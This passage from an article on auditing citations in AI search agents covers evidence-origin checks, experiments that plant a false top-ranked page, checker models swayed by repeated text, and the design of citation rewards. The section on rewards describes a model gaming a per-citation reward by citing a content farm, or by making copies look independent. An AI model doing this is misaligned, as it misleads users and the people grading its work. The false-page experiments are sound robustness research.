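- *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses two common scores, the percentage of citations that are supported and the average number of supported citations per task. The heat pump answer would get 90% and nine.
- *Super Research* (2026) checks whether one reference accounts for a disproportionate share of an answer's citations. This catches an agent that cites one page ten times, but not one that cites ten copies of it once each.
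- Venkit and colleagues find the smallest set of pages that would cover every supported statement. By this measure, only about half of the sources that Bing's chatbot listed were necessary.

The measure used by Venkit and colleagues is good at detecting padding, but it also counts additional sources that confirm a claim as padding. Three pages would cover the three claims about heat pumps, so the measure would count three of the four primary documents on sales as unnecessary, along with the copies.

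The closest thing to a count of origins comes from Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, define a page's evidence root as the origin of its support for the answer's main claim. A language model then makes up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The claim has a citation to a relevant page that the search returned.
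2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages trace back to at least two evidence roots.
4. The answer does not overlook a conflict between sources.
5. If the sources agree, the answer doesn't overstate what they agree on. If they conflict, it says which source holds which view.
6. If they conflict, it weighs their authority, their dates and their internal consistency.

Zhao and colleagues applied these checks to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. Every answer had already passed the company's own correctness test.

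| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with too few separate origins | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict overlooked | 32 | 12.5% |
| Failed a later check | 27 | 10.5% |
| Passed every check | 85 | 33.2% |

A third of these correct answers cited several pages that did not confirm one another. Counting websites would not have revealed this, because almost every answer passes that check. The figures come from one service and mostly Chinese data, so the share could be quite different for ChatGPT or Gemini.

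The checks are also flawed as a general standard, because an answer that cites only the official register for a company's founding date fails the second check, just like an answer that relies on one content farm. It would be better to report the number and quality of a claim's origins, and to let the number required depend on the question.

### Swapping a page for a paraphrase

Observing a live engine can't establish why it cites machine-written pages. Kakimov and colleagues compared pages at the same search rank, but such pages can still differ in subject, publisher and quality. An experiment could isolate the wording:

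1. Researchers save the pages that a search returns for each question.
2. They choose one page by a human author and have a language model reword it. A person confirms that every fact is unchanged.
3. Another person rewords the same page, to show what rewording does by itself.
4. The answering model receives the saved pages several times. The chosen page keeps its position, publisher, date and address, but its text is the original, the machine version or the human paraphrase.
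5. The researchers compare how often the model cites each version.

If the model cites the machine version more often than both others, machine wording is the likely cause. Paraphrases from several companies' models would show whether a model prefers its own wording, as the simulations by Druck and Smith suggested. The researchers could then let the search system rank the pages again to add the effect of source bias in retrieval.

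Such an experiment has to be fairly large. If a model cites the original 30% of the time and the machine-written version 35% of the time, researchers would need about 1,400 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer questions by comparing versions within each question.

### Adding a false page

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) report an experiment of this kind. They generated four fictional webs with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, so that no model could know the answers from its training. They also removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Six models answered the remaining 587 questions ten times each, both with the ordinary search results and with one false article at the top of the first search.

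| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models hardly investigated the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page visits with the false article and 6.45 without it, although it could have made many more. The models remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool fell from 98% correct to 93%, so the questions were answerable.

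True claims in these webs appeared in several articles, while a false claim usually appeared in just one, so a model that looked for independent confirmation would have had a good chance of finding the mistake. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. Shah and Ozgur also tested only the top position, where a false page is most likely to mislead a model. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites another benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly.

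A follow-up should put the false page at several ranks and, for comparison, an accurate page at the top. It should also compare one false page with three paraphrases of it. If a system becomes more confident as the copies accumulate, it is treating them as independent sources. The researchers should record whether the answer mentions that the sources disagree, since a system may pick the right figure without saying so.

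Sources can conflict even when none of them is false. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, studied questions from transplant patients, on which hospitals' handbooks often disagree. An AI system's answer can depend on which handbook it retrieves. Li and colleagues therefore had a model sort the relationship between the sources into five categories, instead of marking each answer against a single correct one. With better retrieval, they found far more disagreement than in earlier estimates. A good test should include conflicts like these too, because otherwise developers may train systems to dismiss whichever source is in the minority.

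### Keeping the evidence

Nobody can repeat an audit if the pages have changed. Some of the pages in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos were gone when they tried to read them. Researchers should save each page's text when they collect the answer, along with the question, the time and place of the search, the full answer, and the search results if the engine shows them. They should also save the detector's score for each page, because companies update their detectors.

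Saved pages let others recheck whether a page supported a claim, where its information came from and whether a newer detector gives the same result. They don't let anyone rerun a commercial engine as it was, because it may use a different model a month later. To make a test repeatable, researchers need a search system that returns the same results every time, like the one Shah and Ozgur built, and several runs per question to allow for randomness in the models.

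Publishing the saved text can raise copyright and privacy problems, and collections of false articles can help propagandists. Shah and Ozgur withheld part of their collection for that reason. Giving other researchers access on request would let them repeat such audits without putting everything back on the web.

### AI systems as checkers

Tracing and grading thousands of pages by hand takes so much work that AI systems will do most of it. They can read quickly, but they don't weigh evidence as a careful person would.

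In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages that argued for opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, then counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Models tended to agree with passages that were more relevant to the question, while scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference or even made agreement less likely. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question substantially increased how often models agreed with a passage.

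The models weren't shown the publisher or the date, so the experiment doesn't show that they ignore a source's reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of reputation on 13 open-weight models, using conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Nearly all the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. But when a statement from the same social media account appeared twice, the models switched from the government's version to the account's.

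Repeated text influenced the models more than the number of sources did. When Schuster and colleagues named two accounts above a single copy of the statement, the models still favoured the government. This sensitivity to repetition is a serious weakness in a checker that has to recognise three copies of one page. Rewording the copies doesn't remove the problem. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes a study, GroupQA, in which paraphrases of one argument changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of varied documents.

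Telling the models that repetition should not influence them reduced its effect but usually didn't remove it. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect by nearly 80%.

Newer models vary widely in how much a source's track record affects which source they side with. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better track record. They then swapped the track records. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Qwen3.8-27B never did, although it correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time. A developer who only asked Qwen to identify the reliable source would wrongly conclude that it took reliability into account.

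The models differed just as widely in their sensitivity to independence. Whether reports came from separate evidence or the same evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol may have decided by track record alone. Explicit rules can help. Adding a principle for weighing evidence made two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models 39 and 47 points more sensitive to track records than an organised list of the evidence did.

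A checker may also mistake a plausible author for a reliable one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), most models judged vague spiritual statements more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, while people preferred the scientist. When the researchers reworded the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models shifted towards the scientist, although the statements were just as empty. On a machine-written health page with an invented doctor's name, the author fits the wording in the same way.

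Models can learn to group pages by origin, at least on prepared examples. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 answers, each with its retrieved pages and the check it should fail. After they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on separate examples, the share of answers it assigned to the correct check rose from 38% to 84%. They kept only examples whose labels other models reproduced and human experts accepted, so real pages are probably harder. Their checker also receives only the pages that the search returned. If two of those pages reword a third that the search didn't return, and neither names it, the checker has little evidence that they share an origin.

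Finally, an AI checker may favour text written by language models, as models did when Laurito and colleagues had them choose between product descriptions. Researchers can test for this by giving the checker a page written by a human and a language model's paraphrase with the same facts. If the checker rates their reliability differently, the wording is affecting its ratings.

### What a reward for citations teaches

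Developers can use a checker's verdicts in training by rewarding a model for each supported citation. This discourages unsupported claims, but it can also teach the model to choose pages that match its claims.

Suppose a model has drafted the sentence "A heat pump cuts heating bills by 40%". A government trial found savings of 10% to 50%, depending on insulation and the fuel the heat pump replaced, while a content farm's page gives 40%. A checker will mark the content farm's page as full support and the trial as partial support at best. The model can earn the reward by correcting its sentence to match the trial, which is what the developer wants, or by keeping the sentence and citing the content farm. If the reward depends only on whether the cited source supports the sentence, both options earn the same, and the second requires no change to the answer. The second option also becomes easier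 as content farms publish pages for more versions of every claim.

WebGPT's developers saw a similar risk with human raters. One alternative is to reward a model for finding a particular source. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a small model that reads a passage from a paper, searches for the work that the author cited there, and earns a reward only for choosing that work, even if another paper says the same thing. But this assumes that the author chose the right source, and authors sometimes copy references they haven't read.

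Zhao and colleagues instead rewarded a model for getting further through their six checks. They kept the retrieved pages fixed, so the model could change only its answer and citations. A separate model then graded the first model's answers to 512 questions.

| First check failed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
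| Too few separate origins | 123 | 172 |
| A later check, or none | 161 | 316 |

Most of the improvement came from the model learning to cite at all. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with independent origins rose only from 57% to 65%. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable because the search had returned no independent source. The experiment didn't test whether the answers became more accurate.

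A model could learn to exploit this reward too, by making copies look independent. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate the questions for which every supporting page has the same origin. An honest answer to one of these questions cannot pass the third check, so if an answer passes, either the judge made a mistake or the model presented copies as confirmation.

### The cost of restricting sources

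A simpler way to keep out bad pages is to let an engine cite only approved publishers. Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated that a very short list, made up of the 25 domains cited most often in their audit, would remove about 97% of the pages flagged as machine written, but also 76% of all citations. For each flagged page, the engine would lose roughly four that the detector had not flagged.

A longer list would do less damage, but any list excludes a new site until someone reviews it, and small sites may never get a review. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good but warn that special interests can capture institutions, and that official accounts can drown out marginalised people who are more credible on a subject. An engine could instead use a list as one sign of reliability and still cite unlisted sources.

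Penalising machine-written text has a different drawback. Suppose a doctor in Hanoi publishes her clinic's infection figures in Vietnamese and uses a language model to translate them into English. The translated page is machine written, but it is a primary source, and nobody else has the figures. A penalty would rank it below a page that a person had copied by hand from a content farm. The penalty would also affect people whose writing a detector had wrongly flagged as machine written. The open detector described earlier made that mistake far more often on pages that mixed English with another language.

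A penalty also might not make answers more accurate. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, accuracy held up as optimised machine-written articles displaced independent evidence. Counting origins would have measured that loss directly.

Tests should therefore report the share of machine-written pages without subtracting it from an engine's score, and mark down claims whose origin nobody can trace. This rule wouldn't penalize the doctor in Hanoi if she explained how her clinic collected the figures. It would still penalize some honest writers, because many people write from experience without documenting it. But they could fix that by adding a sentence or two about how they know, whereas a writer who needs a translation can't easily do without the model.
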